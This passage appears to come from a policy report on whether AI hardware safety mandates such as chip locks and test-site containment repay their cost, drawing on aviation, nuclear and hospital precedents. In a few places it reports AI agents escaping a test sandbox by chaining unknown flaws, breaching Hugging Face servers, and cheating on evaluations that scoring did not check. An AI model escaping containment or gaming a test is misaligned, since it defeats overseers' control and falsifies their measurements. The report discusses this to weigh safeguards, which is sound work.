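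A count of incidents is hard to interpret without the number of test runs. Fifty escapes would be alarming in 10,000 runs and much less so in a billion. The FAA and the airlines could divide their three explosions by flight hours. The number of incidents found also depends on how hard each company looks. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers. If the logs also recorded the number of runs, analysts could calculate a rate.

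Test incidents may overstate the danger in ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board during the breach came from those 198. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses for public versions of ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold.

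Customers run models far more often than testers do. If ordinary use involved 1,000 times as many runs as testing, an incident rate 100 times lower would still produce ten times as many incidents. Some users will also try to cause harm deliberately.

It is even harder to estimate how often an incident would become a disaster. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers but took only limited internal data. Suppose there are ten such breaches a year. If one in 1,000 leads to a $10 billion loss, the yearly chance of disaster is about 1%, and a device that stops half of the disasters saves $50 million a year on average. If the rate is only one in 100,000, the device saves $500,000 a year.

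The FAA had records of explosions and near misses, such as worn wires that could have caused an explosion. It estimated the explosion rate from the explosions and used the near misses to judge how well earlier precautions were working. An AI regulator would have to estimate the rate of disasters from near misses alone.

Even the loss from the Hugging Face breach is unclear. OpenAI says its response came at "significant cost" and delayed its research, but gives no figure. An analyst would also have to decide whether to count the loss of public trust. The FAA counted the fall in air travel after a crash, using a study of Taiwanese airlines. It left out the disruption that might follow if people mistook an explosion for terrorism, because it considered any estimate too speculative.

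### Expert forecasts and capability tests

Analysts can ask experts when there are no accident records. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When the question specified that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%. An event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the answers must have depended partly on the wording or on who received which question.

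In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared experts with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. Participants estimated the probability that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these figures are roughly 0.16% and 0.03% a year. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged.

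No one knows how accurate either group is on such a question. AI researchers know how the systems work but may not be good at forecasting disasters, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years. Both exercises also predate the models and breaches of 2026. A bigger weakness for assessing a mandate is that both groups forecast catastrophes far larger than a $10 billion loss and were not asked how often hardware would prevent one. A forecaster could put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still expect a chip lock to make no difference.

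Capability evaluations such as ExploitGym measure what a model can do now. A low score can indicate that some harms are unlikely for a while, since a model that cannot exploit software flaws will struggle to break out of a network. A high score shows what a model can do under favourable conditions, but not how often it would try or whether defenders would stop it.

The scores can also be wrong. Most of the agents on the message board had already got the correct answer by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring software did not check how they had found it. Capability evaluations are therefore more useful for deciding which models a mandate should cover than for estimating the yearly chance of a disaster.

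### Why effectiveness is the least studied factor

Researchers cannot measure how well a device works before somebody builds it, and even a working prototype of a location check cannot show how much smuggling it would deter. Yet an error in S changes the benefit as much as an error in P.

S is the product of three numbers: the share of dangerous systems that have the device, the chance that it works when needed, and the share of those cases that existing safeguards would miss. If these are 60%, 80% and 50%, S is 24%. Although each number is at least 50%, together they reduce the benefit in the running example to $48 million a year, less than the device costs. If P already allows for existing safeguards, as the FAA's did after the agency halved its forecast, the analyst has to leave out the third number to avoid counting those safeguards twice.

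The value of covering more systems depends on which systems are added. The FAA estimated that its equipment would cost about $8 million per life saved on new passenger aircraft and about $17.5 billion on new cargo aircraft, which carry only a small crew. It still required the equipment on new cargo aircraft, but not on existing ones, where an FAA official quoted in Claims Journal (2008) found the benefits hard to quantify beyond "the obvious benefit of the value of the pilots". A regulator could make a similar mistake by requiring expensive containment in every AI data centre when most of the danger came from a few test sites.

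Equipping aircraft also takes time, and the FAA accounted for 61 million flight hours on aircraft without the equipment. AVweb's *Airlines* reports that the airlines' trade group later asked to postpone a December 2014 deadline because the FAA was behind schedule in approving the kits.

The FAA could test whether the equipment worked without waiting for an explosion, by measuring how often a tank contained flammable vapour. On warm days, a heated tank without the equipment contained flammable vapour about half the time during the climb. With equipment that met the rule's limits, the figure was below 0.5%. Airbus objected that the equipment was only 67% to 87% effective, and the FAA replied that the designs it had approved performed better than the rule required.

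An AI regulator could similarly test how often agents get past a containment device. The result might not last, because agents, unlike fuel vapour, can look for weaknesses. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the breach, but its agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

The overlap with existing safeguards may be the hardest part to measure. Suppose two safeguards each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both, but if the same flaw defeats both, as many as 10% do. OpenAI's technical report recommends overlapping, independent controls and warns against assuming that any one is fully robust. This advice is a good argument for hardware, since a software flaw cannot restore a connection when the cable is missing.

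Better monitoring, like the audits in the earlier comparison, still reduces how much harm the hardware can prevent. If monitoring stopped 80% of the disasters in the running example, a device that stopped half of the rest would save only $20 million a year.

### Whether to wait for better data

A sceptic would say that an unmeasured benefit should not justify a measured cost. The Air Transport Association argued similarly, telling the White House that the FAA had not shown that the rule's benefits justified its costs. FedEx added that money for safety was finite. An AI developer could likewise spend the money for a speculative device on monitoring or more security staff instead.

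An advocate would reply that the data will come only after a disaster. The FAA told Airbus and several airlines that delaying its rule for more research would be a mistake, because near misses were still happening and a remedy was already available.

The sceptic's rule in effect estimates every unmeasured benefit at zero. After the Hugging Face breach, that estimate is almost certainly too low for isolated test networks. But the advocate's reply could justify any device against any imaginable disaster. The FAA had a stronger case, because three explosions were on record and the equipment had already worked in flight.

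A regulator could collect some of the missing data on AI before a disaster occurs. Incident logs would improve estimates of how often models escape, and attacks on prototypes would show how often the equipment withstands them. The regulator could gather both while engineers designed the more ambitious chips, which would take years anyway. Isolated test networks need no new chip, so postponing them to gather data would leave dangerous tests less protected.

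## Decision rules when the probabilities are disputed

An analyst who cannot estimate the yearly chance of a disaster can still calculate how high it would have to be for a device to repay its cost. In this break-even analysis, the device's yearly cost C, divided by the loss L from one disaster, gives the cut in yearly probability that the device must achieve:

Required cut = C / L

In the earlier illustration, a 1% slowdown of a year's AI chips cost $3.6 billion. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, a device that costs this much must cut the yearly chance of disaster by at least 0.36 percentage points to break even. If the device stops only one disaster in ten, the initial chance must be at least 3.6% a year. The table repeats the calculation for other losses.

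| Loss from one disaster | Cut needed | Initial yearly risk needed if the device stops one in ten | If it stops half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$10 billion** | 36 points | More than 100% | 72% |
| **$100 billion** | 3.6 points | 36% | 7.2% |
| **$1 trillion** | 0.36 points | 3.6% | 0.72% |
| **$10 trillion** | 0.036 points | 0.36% | 0.072% |

The device could also cover its cost by preventing smaller harms, but at $100 million an incident, it would have to prevent 36 a year. The two kinds of benefit add up, so if the device prevented ten such incidents a year, it would cover $1 billion of its cost and would need to cut the chance of the $1 trillion disaster by only 0.26 percentage points to cover the rest.

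Break-even analysis can end some arguments. Two analysts who put the chance of the $1 trillion disaster at 5% and 10% can stop debating it, because a device that stops one in ten such disasters is worth buying at either figure. If they say 1% and 5%, the calculation shows that they need to settle the probability but doesn't help them do so. They also need to agree on the size of the loss and how often the device works. A low break-even probability is not evidence that the real risk exceeds it.

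### Cockpit doors and air marshals

After the hijackings of September 2001, the United States required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors to more than 6,000 aircraft, at a cost of about $40 million a year. It also expanded its force of armed air marshals from 33 to several thousand, which cost the government and the airlines about $900 million a year.

In *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), Stewart and Mueller compared cockpit doors with air marshals. They assumed that without new security an attack like that of 2001 would kill about 3,000 people every ten years, or 300 a year. They credited checks before boarding with removing half of this risk, and divided the other half equally among the doors, resistance by passengers and crew, and air marshals. They then credited the marshals with only a tenth of their share, because marshals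 would be on only about one hijacked flight in ten. On these assumptions, the doors save about 50 lives a year at $800,000 per life, and the marshals save about five at $180 million per life. If a life is valued at $10 million, the doors are worth their cost if such an attack would otherwise happen at least once in 125 years, while the marshals are worth theirs only if there would otherwise be nearly two attacks a year.

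The equal division was a guess, but the result hardly depends on it. The doors would still cost less than $10 million per life saved if they removed only 1.33% of the risk. The marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if none of the other measures on the list worked.

In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, Stewart and Mueller (2013) later added the economic damage of an attack, which brought the average loss to $50 billion. They calculated thresholds for three measures that would supplement the cockpit doors and other existing security, including a lightweight barrier that blocks access to the cockpit while the door is open in flight.

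| Measure | Yearly cost | Extra reduction in risk | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secondary barrier** | $13.5 million | 5 points | 0.5% a year |
| **Armed pilots** | $22 million | 2 points | 2% a year |
| **Air marshals** | $1.2 billion | 1 point | 2.4 attacks a year |

The marshals' one percentage point is rounded up from an estimate of 0.6. Without the rounding, it would take four attacks a year to justify their cost. Stewart and Mueller also found that the barrier and twice as many armed pilots would provide almost as much protection as the marshals did. With those in place, keeping the full force of marshals instead of a quarter of it would cost an extra $900 million a year and reduce the risk by another 0.1 points. It would take 18 attacks a year to justify that expense.

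Stewart and Mueller concede that attackers may adapt and that security measures may not fail independently. The scarcity of attacks is also weaker evidence against the marshals than it looks, because they were flying throughout the period and may have deterred some attackers. But deterrence would have to be very strong to close such a large gap. In a later study, Stewart and Mueller again found that the marshals failed a cost-benefit test, while police work and sniffer dogs passed.

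Break-even analysis worked well here because the thresholds were far outside the range of plausible estimates. Hardly anyone expected two such attacks a year. The AI chip device is a harder case because informed people could easily disagree about whether the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster is above or below 3.6%.

### Filtered vents

In a severe accident at an older boiling-water reactor, operators may have to release steam to stop the containment, the strong shell around the reactor, from bursting. At Fukushima in 2011, the vents had no filters, and radioactive releases through them contaminated a wide area, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*. In March 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered reliable vents at all 31 US reactors of similar design, and its staff then considered whether to require further measures.

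NRC's *Evaluation of Options* compared a stronger vent, able to work after the core had melted, with a vent that also had a filter. The staff did not classify either as necessary for adequate protection, so they analysed costs and benefits under the backfit rule. Their best estimate was one relevant accident in 50,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and they also tried a rate ten times higher.

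| Present value per reactor | Stronger vent | Filtered vent |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| **Benefit at the best estimate** | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| **Net benefit at the best estimate** | −$1.25 million | −$14.8 million |
| **Net benefit at ten times the accident rate** | $5.7 million | −$2.7 million |

Neither vent breaks even at the staff's best estimate of accident frequency. The stronger vent would break even if accidents were 2.6 times as likely as estimated, or one in about 19,000 reactor-years. The filtered vent would break even only if they were 12 times as likely, or one in about 4,150.

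The staff recommended filters anyway. They said the backfit rule lets the agency count benefits it cannot put in dollars, such as an extra barrier against release, easier management of an accident, and protection against errors in their own estimates. Those errors could be large. The best estimate of the filter's benefit included $600,000 for avoided damage outside the plant. In a pessimistic simulation, damage outside the plant reached $33 billion, which raised the $600,000 to $11.6 million. Many European reactors had already used filters for years.

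The nuclear industry and the agency's own advisory committee preferred a performance standard, which would require operators to keep radioactive material in but let them use water sprays, the pool of water beneath the reactor, a filter or some combination. Kearney (2013), in *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents*, reports that the staff replied that this would work but take too long.

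On 19 March 2013 the commissioners voted 3–2 against ordering filters. Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013) reports that the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, wanted the order and that the other dissenter, William Ostendorff, wanted filters through a slower rulemaking. NRC (2013) told Congressman Edward Markey that operators would instead have to upgrade or replace their vents. The commissioners also began work on a rule about retaining radioactive material. ENR's *NRC Moves on a Post-Fukushima Recommendation* reports that the industry's trade body praised the postponement of filters, while Senator Barbara Boxer said the agency should accept the advice of safety experts. In 2015 the commission ended the rulemaking without requiring filters.

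Advocates of filters could have pointed out that five commercial reactors had suffered major meltdowns by 2011 (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That rate, about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, is high enough for the filtered vent to repay its full cost. The industry could have answered that Chernobyl was a different kind of reactor and that few American plants face tsunamis.

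The commissioners, however, were choosing between two devices. Adding a filter to the stronger vent costs another $14.1 million and brings another $0.56 million in benefits, so it breaks even only if there is an accident about once every 2,000 reactor-years, which is more often than even the historical record suggests. The majority's choice looks right on the staff's damage figures but much more doubtful on the pessimistic simulation.

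### Choosing without agreed odds

When a threshold falls within the disputed range, a regulator still needs a rule for deciding, and different rules can lead to different choices. In this example, a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and some experts put its yearly chance at 5% while others put it at 0.5%. The regulator can do nothing, require the $3.6 billion chip device, or require containment at 50 test centres. The device stops one disaster in ten. Containment costs $425 million a year, based on the earlier figure of $8.5 million per centre, and is assumed to stop 3% of disasters.

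| Net benefit per year | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **No equipment** | 0 | 0 |
| **Chip device** | $1.4 billion | −$3.1 billion |
| **Containment at test centres** | $1.1 billion | −$0.3 billion |

#### Expected value

Under the expected value rule, the regulator gives each forecast a weight and chooses the option with the best average. With equal weights, containment gains about $0.4 billion a year and the chip device loses about $0.9 billion. Containment is better than doing nothing if the regulator gives the 5% forecast more than about 20% weight. The chip device is the best of the three options only if that weight exceeds about 90%.

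Governments normally follow this rule and go by the average. Stewart and Mueller explain that an individual may reasonably pay extra to avoid ruin, but a government can absorb large losses. The rule has two weaknesses when applied to AI. Nobody has a good way to choose the weights, since neither group of experts has a record of predicting AI disasters. And the reason for ignoring risk aversion no longer holds if the loss is so large that the country could not recover.

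#### Maximin

Maximin chooses the option with the least bad worst case. It needs no probabilities, so it is attractive when people cannot agree on them. But the disaster is possible under all three options. The worst case is a loss of $1 trillion with no equipment and $1.0036 trillion with the chip device, so a regulator who followed the rule literally would choose no equipment.

A common variation compares each option's average loss under the most pessimistic forecast. At a 5% risk, society can expect to lose $50 billion a year with no equipment, $48.9 billion with containment and $48.6 billion with the chip device. The regulator would then buy the chip device, even if almost every expert thought the risk was 0.5%.

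Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, wrote in *Maximin* (2020) that the maximin rule is generally a terrible idea for regulation. He allowed exceptions, mainly where the worst case is catastrophic and officials cannot assign probabilities to it. Even then, he was wary of using the rule if removing the danger would be very expensive or would sacrifice very large gains. He noted that new technologies may have a small chance of producing "miracles", which he saw as the mirror image of worst cases. By his criteria, there is a reasonable argument for cheap containment of dangerous tests, but a weaker one for slowing down every AI chip, because some of the lost computing power might have gone into medical research.

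#### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open is valuable in itself. Chip designs are hard to reverse because the money spent on engineering can't be recovered, even if the government later drops the requirement.

Suppose the chip device instead required a single $20 billion redesign, with benefits over the next ten years. It would save $5 billion a year if the risk is 5%, and $0.5 billion a year if it is 0.5%. If the two forecasts are equally likely, buying now gains an average of $7.5 billion before discounting. If a year of study would settle which forecast is right, waiting gains an average of $12.5 billion, because the government would buy only if the risk is 5%, for a net gain of $25 billion over the remaining nine years. If the study is inconclusive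 and the government buys anyway, the average gain is only $4.75 billion. Waiting is better than buying now if the study has more than about a 35% chance of settling the question.

That may be realistic for questions about the device, which attacks on a prototype could help answer. But a regulator who began with equal odds on the two forecasts would still give the higher one 49% after a year without a disaster.

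Disasters are irreversible too, so the same principle can favour early protection. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that delaying the adoption of a technology with large benefits can be best if its harms are irreversible. They are writing about adopting the technology itself, and delaying AI would have its own drawbacks. A regulator can sometimes keep both options open, for example by requiring chip designers to leave room for a secure processor while it decides whether to require the processor itself.

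#### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for long-term problems whose probabilities are disputed. Analysts run several possible plans through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a plan does badly, revise the plan to cope with them, and run the model again. They aim for a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none. RAND has used the method with water agencies in southern California, which have to build reservoirs and pipes without knowing how much rain will fall.

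Containment at test centres is a small example of such a plan. It is about $0.3 billion a year worse than the chip device if the risk is 5%, and about $0.3 billion a year worse than no equipment if the risk is 0.5%. Each of the other two options could be at least $1.4 billion worse than the best choice. A fuller analysis would also vary the loss, the effectiveness of each device and the time needed to install it. It might favour a staged plan, in which containment comes first and the chip requirement begins only if incidents pass a set level.

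The results depend on which futures the analysts include and on what they count as acceptable. If they left out the 5% forecast, doing nothing would look robust. If they added a 20% forecast, the chip device would gain $16.4 billion a year in that future and containment only about $5.6 billion, so containment would no longer look like a safe compromise. But the method makes these choices visible, and critics can rerun the model with their own.

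### When the worst losses dominate the average

All of these calculations use a single size of disaster. Real disasters may vary in size, and the answer then depends on how quickly they become less likely as they become larger.

A $10 billion disaster with a 1% yearly chance adds $100 million to the expected loss each year. If a disaster ten times as large is always 100 times less likely, the $100 billion disaster adds $10 million, the $1 trillion disaster adds $1 million, and the total never exceeds about $111 million. If it is only ten times less likely, each larger disaster adds another $100 million, and the total keeps growing for as long as the analyst includes larger ones. Statisticians call the second pattern a fat tail.

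The economist Martin Weitzman based an argument about climate change on fat tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Extreme events are rare, so there is little data on how likely they are, and this ignorance makes the tail of the probability distribution fatter. People also value each remaining dollar more as they become poorer. Weitzman showed that under some common assumptions these two effects make the expected loss infinite, so society should give up almost anything to reduce the risk, a result he called the dismal theorem. To get a usable answer, an analyst has to limit how bad the worst outcome can be, and the answer is very sensitive to that limit.

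William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is fat enough and the harm from losing income grows without limit as income approaches zero. People do not behave as though the second condition were true, since they accept small risks of death every day for modest rewards. Taken literally, the theorem could also justify unlimited spending on protection against asteroids or any other threat to civilisation. Nordhaus added that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, including a failure to change policy as the evidence mounted.

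Nordhaus seems right that no government should act on an infinite expected loss. His point that policy can be changed in time is less reassuring for AI if a disaster could unfold in days. Weitzman's warning also holds when the expected loss is finite, because the outcomes with the least data can still account for most of it.

Even a finite limit on the loss can greatly change the break-even calculation. At $14.2 million each, the deaths of a tenth of Americans, about 34 million people, would be valued at about $483 trillion. To break even, the $3.6 billion device would have to cut the yearly chance of such a loss by only 0.00075 percentage points, about a fortieth of the 0.03% a year implied by the superforecasters' estimate for a disaster on that scale worldwide. With losses this large, the device would be worth its cost even under sceptical forecasts of disaster if it reduced the risk slightly,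 so the dispute is mainly about whether it would reduce the risk at all.

### How much to spend on extinction risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the value of a statistical life. If Americans value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

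His model adds the effectiveness of the spending. Society faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period and can reduce it by giving up consumption beforehand. With spending x, the risk is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly spending reduces it. In the main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and the period is ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations.

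In this case, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure is 5.9%. If society also values one future generation as large as the present one, it is 29.5%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including initial risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and the spending ineffective.

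The main result, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life. At about $85,000 of GDP per person, that spending comes to about $134,000 each, while a cut of 0.33 percentage points in the risk of death is worth only about $33,000. The model seems to count only one year's lost consumption against ten years of spending. If so, the figures from the simulations are also too high, and more of the simulations should have ended at zero. In the main case, even spending one year's GDP would be too much, because each person would get about $25,000 of safety for $85,000. The simpler calculation of 5% a year avoids this problem, but it estimates the value of removing the whole risk, not the effect of any spending. According to DT Next, the publisher included the paper in a book of conference papers without waiting for journals to review them.

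Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure with a different method. They find that even if the risk is about 1%, the low end of AI experts' estimates, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year. But this figure assumes that the payment guarantees a good outcome, so it too is the value of removing all of the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that models of this kind assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives.

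In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue, without a detailed economic model, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the lives of people alive now, already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They say governments could add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. They are replying to longtermists, who hold that the main reason to prevent extinction is the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They object that this reasoning would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which a democratic government could not ask of its citizens.

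A programme that cut the chance of everyone in the United States dying by one in 100,000 would save an expected 3,400 American lives, worth about $48 billion. A longtermist might reply that extinction is much worse than the sum of the deaths, because it also ends everything people have built and might have built. Shulman and Thornley's approach allows for that view, but only to the extent that citizens are willing to pay to act on it.

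### Why a large budget does not justify a particular device

One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and the $3.6 billion chip device would take up little more than 1% of that budget. The budget has to cover everything that reduces the risk, including research, audits, monitoring, better security and perhaps slower development. Even if the country can easily afford the device, it should be compared with these other uses of the money.

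When the possible loss is this large, almost any measure can pass a break-even test. Cutting the yearly chance of extinction by one in a million saves an expected 340 American lives, worth about $4.8 billion. If the chip device cut that chance by two in a million, it would bring $9.7 billion in benefits at a cost of $3.6 billion. Better monitoring at the same price might cut it by ten in a million and catch most of the cases that the device would have stopped. If the device then cut the chance by only another half in a million, its benefits would fall to $2.4 billion and it would no longer be worth buying. The full force of air marshals was similarly not worth its cost once cheaper measures already provided most of the same protection.

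The models also do not show that hardware reduces the risk at all. Jones assumes a level of effectiveness for spending in general, so his model would give the same result whether $3.6 billion went to a chip lock or to safety research.

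## Who pays and who gains

A cost-benefit analysis adds up a mandate's costs but doesn't show who pays them. Chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers and their customers each pay a share, and the firm that has to install the device may pay only a small part of the total.

### How the cost moves down the chain

Suppose a rule requires a safety device that adds $200 to the cost of making a chip that sells for $37,500. The chipmaker can raise its price to cloud companies, which can raise the hourly rent they charge AI developers, and the developers can charge their customers more. If every firm passed on the full amount and the chip worked continuously for five years, the device would add about half a cent an hour, or about 0.2% of an illustrative rent of $2 an hour.

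A 1% slowdown would add about two cents to the cost of work that previously took an hour on a rented chip. The rent covers electricity, buildings and staff as well as the chip, so a slower chip wastes a little of each.

Firms can usually pass on only part of a cost. In a competitive market, the buyers' share depends on how strongly each side reacts to the price:

Buyers' share = Eₛ / (Eₛ + E_d)

Here Eₛ is the percentage by which sellers expand output when the price rises by 1%, and E_d is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If Eₛ is 3 and E_d is 1, buyers pay 75% of the cost, or $150 of the $200. If factories are already making as many chips as they can, Eₛ is close to zero and the chipmaker pays nearly all of the cost, because it was already charging as much as buyers would pay for the limited supply. A monopolist, by contrast, passes on half the cost in the textbook case,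 where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises.

Sellers also find it harder to pass on to customers a cost that their rivals don't face. The Chip Security Act would not apply to Chinese chips, so a foreign customer who could use those instead might refuse to pay more for American ones.

The final customers' share of the cost is the product of the shares that each company in the chain passes on. If the chipmaker passes on half of the $200, and the cloud company and the developer each pass on 80% of what reaches them, the chipmaker pays $100, the cloud company $20, the developer $16 and the final customers $64. Congress has much less control over who finally pays than over who installs the device.

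### Fixed costs and small firms

A per-chip cost takes up the same share of a small chip budget as of a large one. At $200 per chip, a developer with 1,000 chips pays $200,000 and one with a million chips pays $200 million.

Designing safety hardware is a fixed cost, so it adds more to the cost of each chip for a small chipmaker than for a large one. If designing a secure processor costs $50 million, a chipmaker that sells five million chips spends $10 on each, while a rival that sells 50,000 spends $1,000. The rival can't add $1,000 to its price, because customers would buy from the larger firm. A hardware mandate could therefore favour Nvidia over a new chipmaker while affecting AI developers fairly equally, since they would buy or rent chips with the device already inside.

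### California's hospitals

California's hospitals have argued for three decades about the cost of mandatory earthquake safety work. After an earthquake in 1971 wrecked several hospitals, the state set strict standards for new hospital buildings but not for existing ones. The Northridge earthquake of January 1994 then damaged 11 hospitals, and eight of the 91 acute-care hospitals in Los Angeles County had to evacuate some or all of their patients. Later that year the legislature required hospitals to upgrade existing buildings too, but provided no money for the work. Hospitals had until 2008 to strengthen or stop using buildings that might collapse, and until 2030 to make sure the rest could keep working after an earthquake.

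*Updating the Costs of Compliance for California's Hospital Seismic Safety Standards*, a RAND study (Preston, LaTourrette and colleagues, 2019), estimates that meeting the 2030 standard would cost $34 billion if hospitals retrofitted every deficient building and $143 billion if they replaced every structurally inadequate building. Both figures assume that construction prices rise faster as the deadline approaches. In 2019 prices, they are $25 billion and $105 billion.

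The California Hospital Association, which paid for the study, often quotes the range. Some of the money would go to improvements other than earthquake safety, since a new hospital also has larger rooms and modern equipment. Preston and colleagues thought up to $26 billion of the work might be renovation that hospitals would have done anyway. But they left out interest, which could double the cost of a project. They also did not estimate the benefits, so the study cannot be used to judge whether the standard is worthwhile.

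In 2001 about 1,000 buildings, roughly 40% of the total, were in the most dangerous class. The legislature allowed extensions of the 2008 deadline to 2013, then to 2020, and then for up to four more years. Officials also adopted a more refined method of estimating risk, which took hundreds of buildings out of the most dangerous class without any construction.

Hospitals then asked for more time to meet the 2030 deadline. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let any hospital apply for another five years. He wrote in his *SB 1432 Veto Message* (2024) that hospitals had known about the deadline for 30 years and that extensions should go only to those with a demonstrated need. He signed a narrower bill for small, rural and some other hospitals, according to KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions*. It allows three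 more years, and the California Hospital Association's *2024 legislative scorecard* (2024) mentions a possible two more after that.

KFF Health News reports that the association's president told Newsom before the veto that many hospitals would miss the deadline and "be forced by state law to close". Some evidence supports this. Preston and colleagues estimated that the cost of retrofitting would raise the share of hospitals in severe financial distress from 22% to 40%, and they cite research that found more closures among hospitals with higher earthquake costs. But hospitals in distress usually survive. Of the American rural hospitals that another study rated at medium or high risk of distress between 2003 and 2013, only 3.4% closed.

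Small hospitals have the most to fear from the cost of earthquake standards. *Mendocino Coast hospital board to vote Thursday on borrowing* (Coryell, 2026) describes a hospital district with $18.7 million in the bank that was considering borrowing up to $20 million for earthquake work. Ventura County plans to close Santa Paula Hospital, which will not meet the 2030 standard, and says it has no money to replace it (Orozco, 2026, *Santa Paula Hospital will close with no plans for a replacement*).

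Many larger hospitals have not finished the work either. World Journal's *灣區醫院重建 接軌抗震新標準*, a Chinese-language report from June 2026, gives the association's estimate that hospitals have spent $60 billion and need another $75 billion. It also reports that 45% of hospitals fell short of the 2030 standard in 2025.

### Four ways to ease the burden

Public grants would protect services directly. Preston and colleagues put the cost of retrofitting the two most vulnerable groups, small remote hospitals and those run by local health districts, at $3.4 billion in 2019 prices, about 14% of the cost of retrofitting every hospital. State aid has been far smaller and has had other purposes. WTOP News' *California lawmakers rush $25 million to hospitals without knowing who qualifies* (2026) describes a $25 million fund for hospitals with less than ten days of cash. RAND's average for strengthening just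 one building with beds is $39 million. Grants also reward hospitals for waiting, because those that paid for the work on time get nothing.

California's loan insurance has not filled the gap. By 2016 it covered only 18 hospital projects. Financially strong hospitals can borrow cheaply without it, and the weakest may not qualify.

Raising prices to cover the cost requires no public money, but insurers and government programmes limit what hospitals can charge. AI developers have more freedom to set prices, though a small developer cannot charge much more than a large competitor for a similar service.

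A longer deadline spreads the spending over more years but leaves people exposed for longer. Newsom cited a federal forecast of a 72% chance of a major earthquake in northern California in the 30 years from 2014 to 2043. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of such an earthquake during a five-year delay is about 19%. Repeated extensions also encourage firms to wait. Preston and colleagues heard in interviews that some hospitals expected the state to relax the policy again, which may have led those hospitals to put off the work.

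Exemptions cost the exempt firms nothing, and for hospitals they can be fairly safe. Los Angeles coped after the 1994 earthquake because other hospitals had room for the evacuated patients. Preston and colleagues therefore discuss requiring enough earthquake-proof beds in each region and letting hospitals trade permits to keep beds that are not earthquake-proof. This works because a safe bed at one hospital can replace an unsafe bed at another. Exemptions are riskier for AI because a well-contained model at one company does not offset the danger from an uncontained model at another.

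### Should the firm or the public pay?

The efficiency argument for making firms pay comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that a firm that does not bear the harm it causes will cause too much of it. If an AI developer has to buy its own containment equipment, the price of its service reflects the cost of running it safely, and the developer has a reason to look for cheaper equipment. If the government refunds every dollar, the developer has no reason to prefer a $40 million device to a $60 million one. It also seems fair that the people who profit from or use a risky product should pay to make it safer.

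Supporters of public funding reply that some safety equipment protects everyone, including people who never buy the product. Taxpayers fund the army for this reason, and Congress once set aside money to pay telephone companies for equipment that helped the police tap calls. Preston and colleagues make a similar case for helping hospitals, since anyone near the next earthquake may need one. Unlike a hospital preparing for an earthquake, however, a developer creates the danger that its model will escape.

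On this reasoning, developers should pay for containment. It is less clear who should pay for location checks. Smugglers break the law, and the whole country benefits from stopping them, but chipmakers earn money from chips that are later smuggled. Using public money also adds a cost, because taxes discourage some work and investment. A 1992 White House circular put this loss at 25 cents per dollar raised. At that rate, a $60 million device would cost society $75 million if taxpayers bought it.

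The government could also pay for the design and leave firms to pay for each chip. If it published a tested design for a secure processor, small chipmakers would avoid most of the fixed cost, and all chipmakers would still have a reason to make the part cheaply.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

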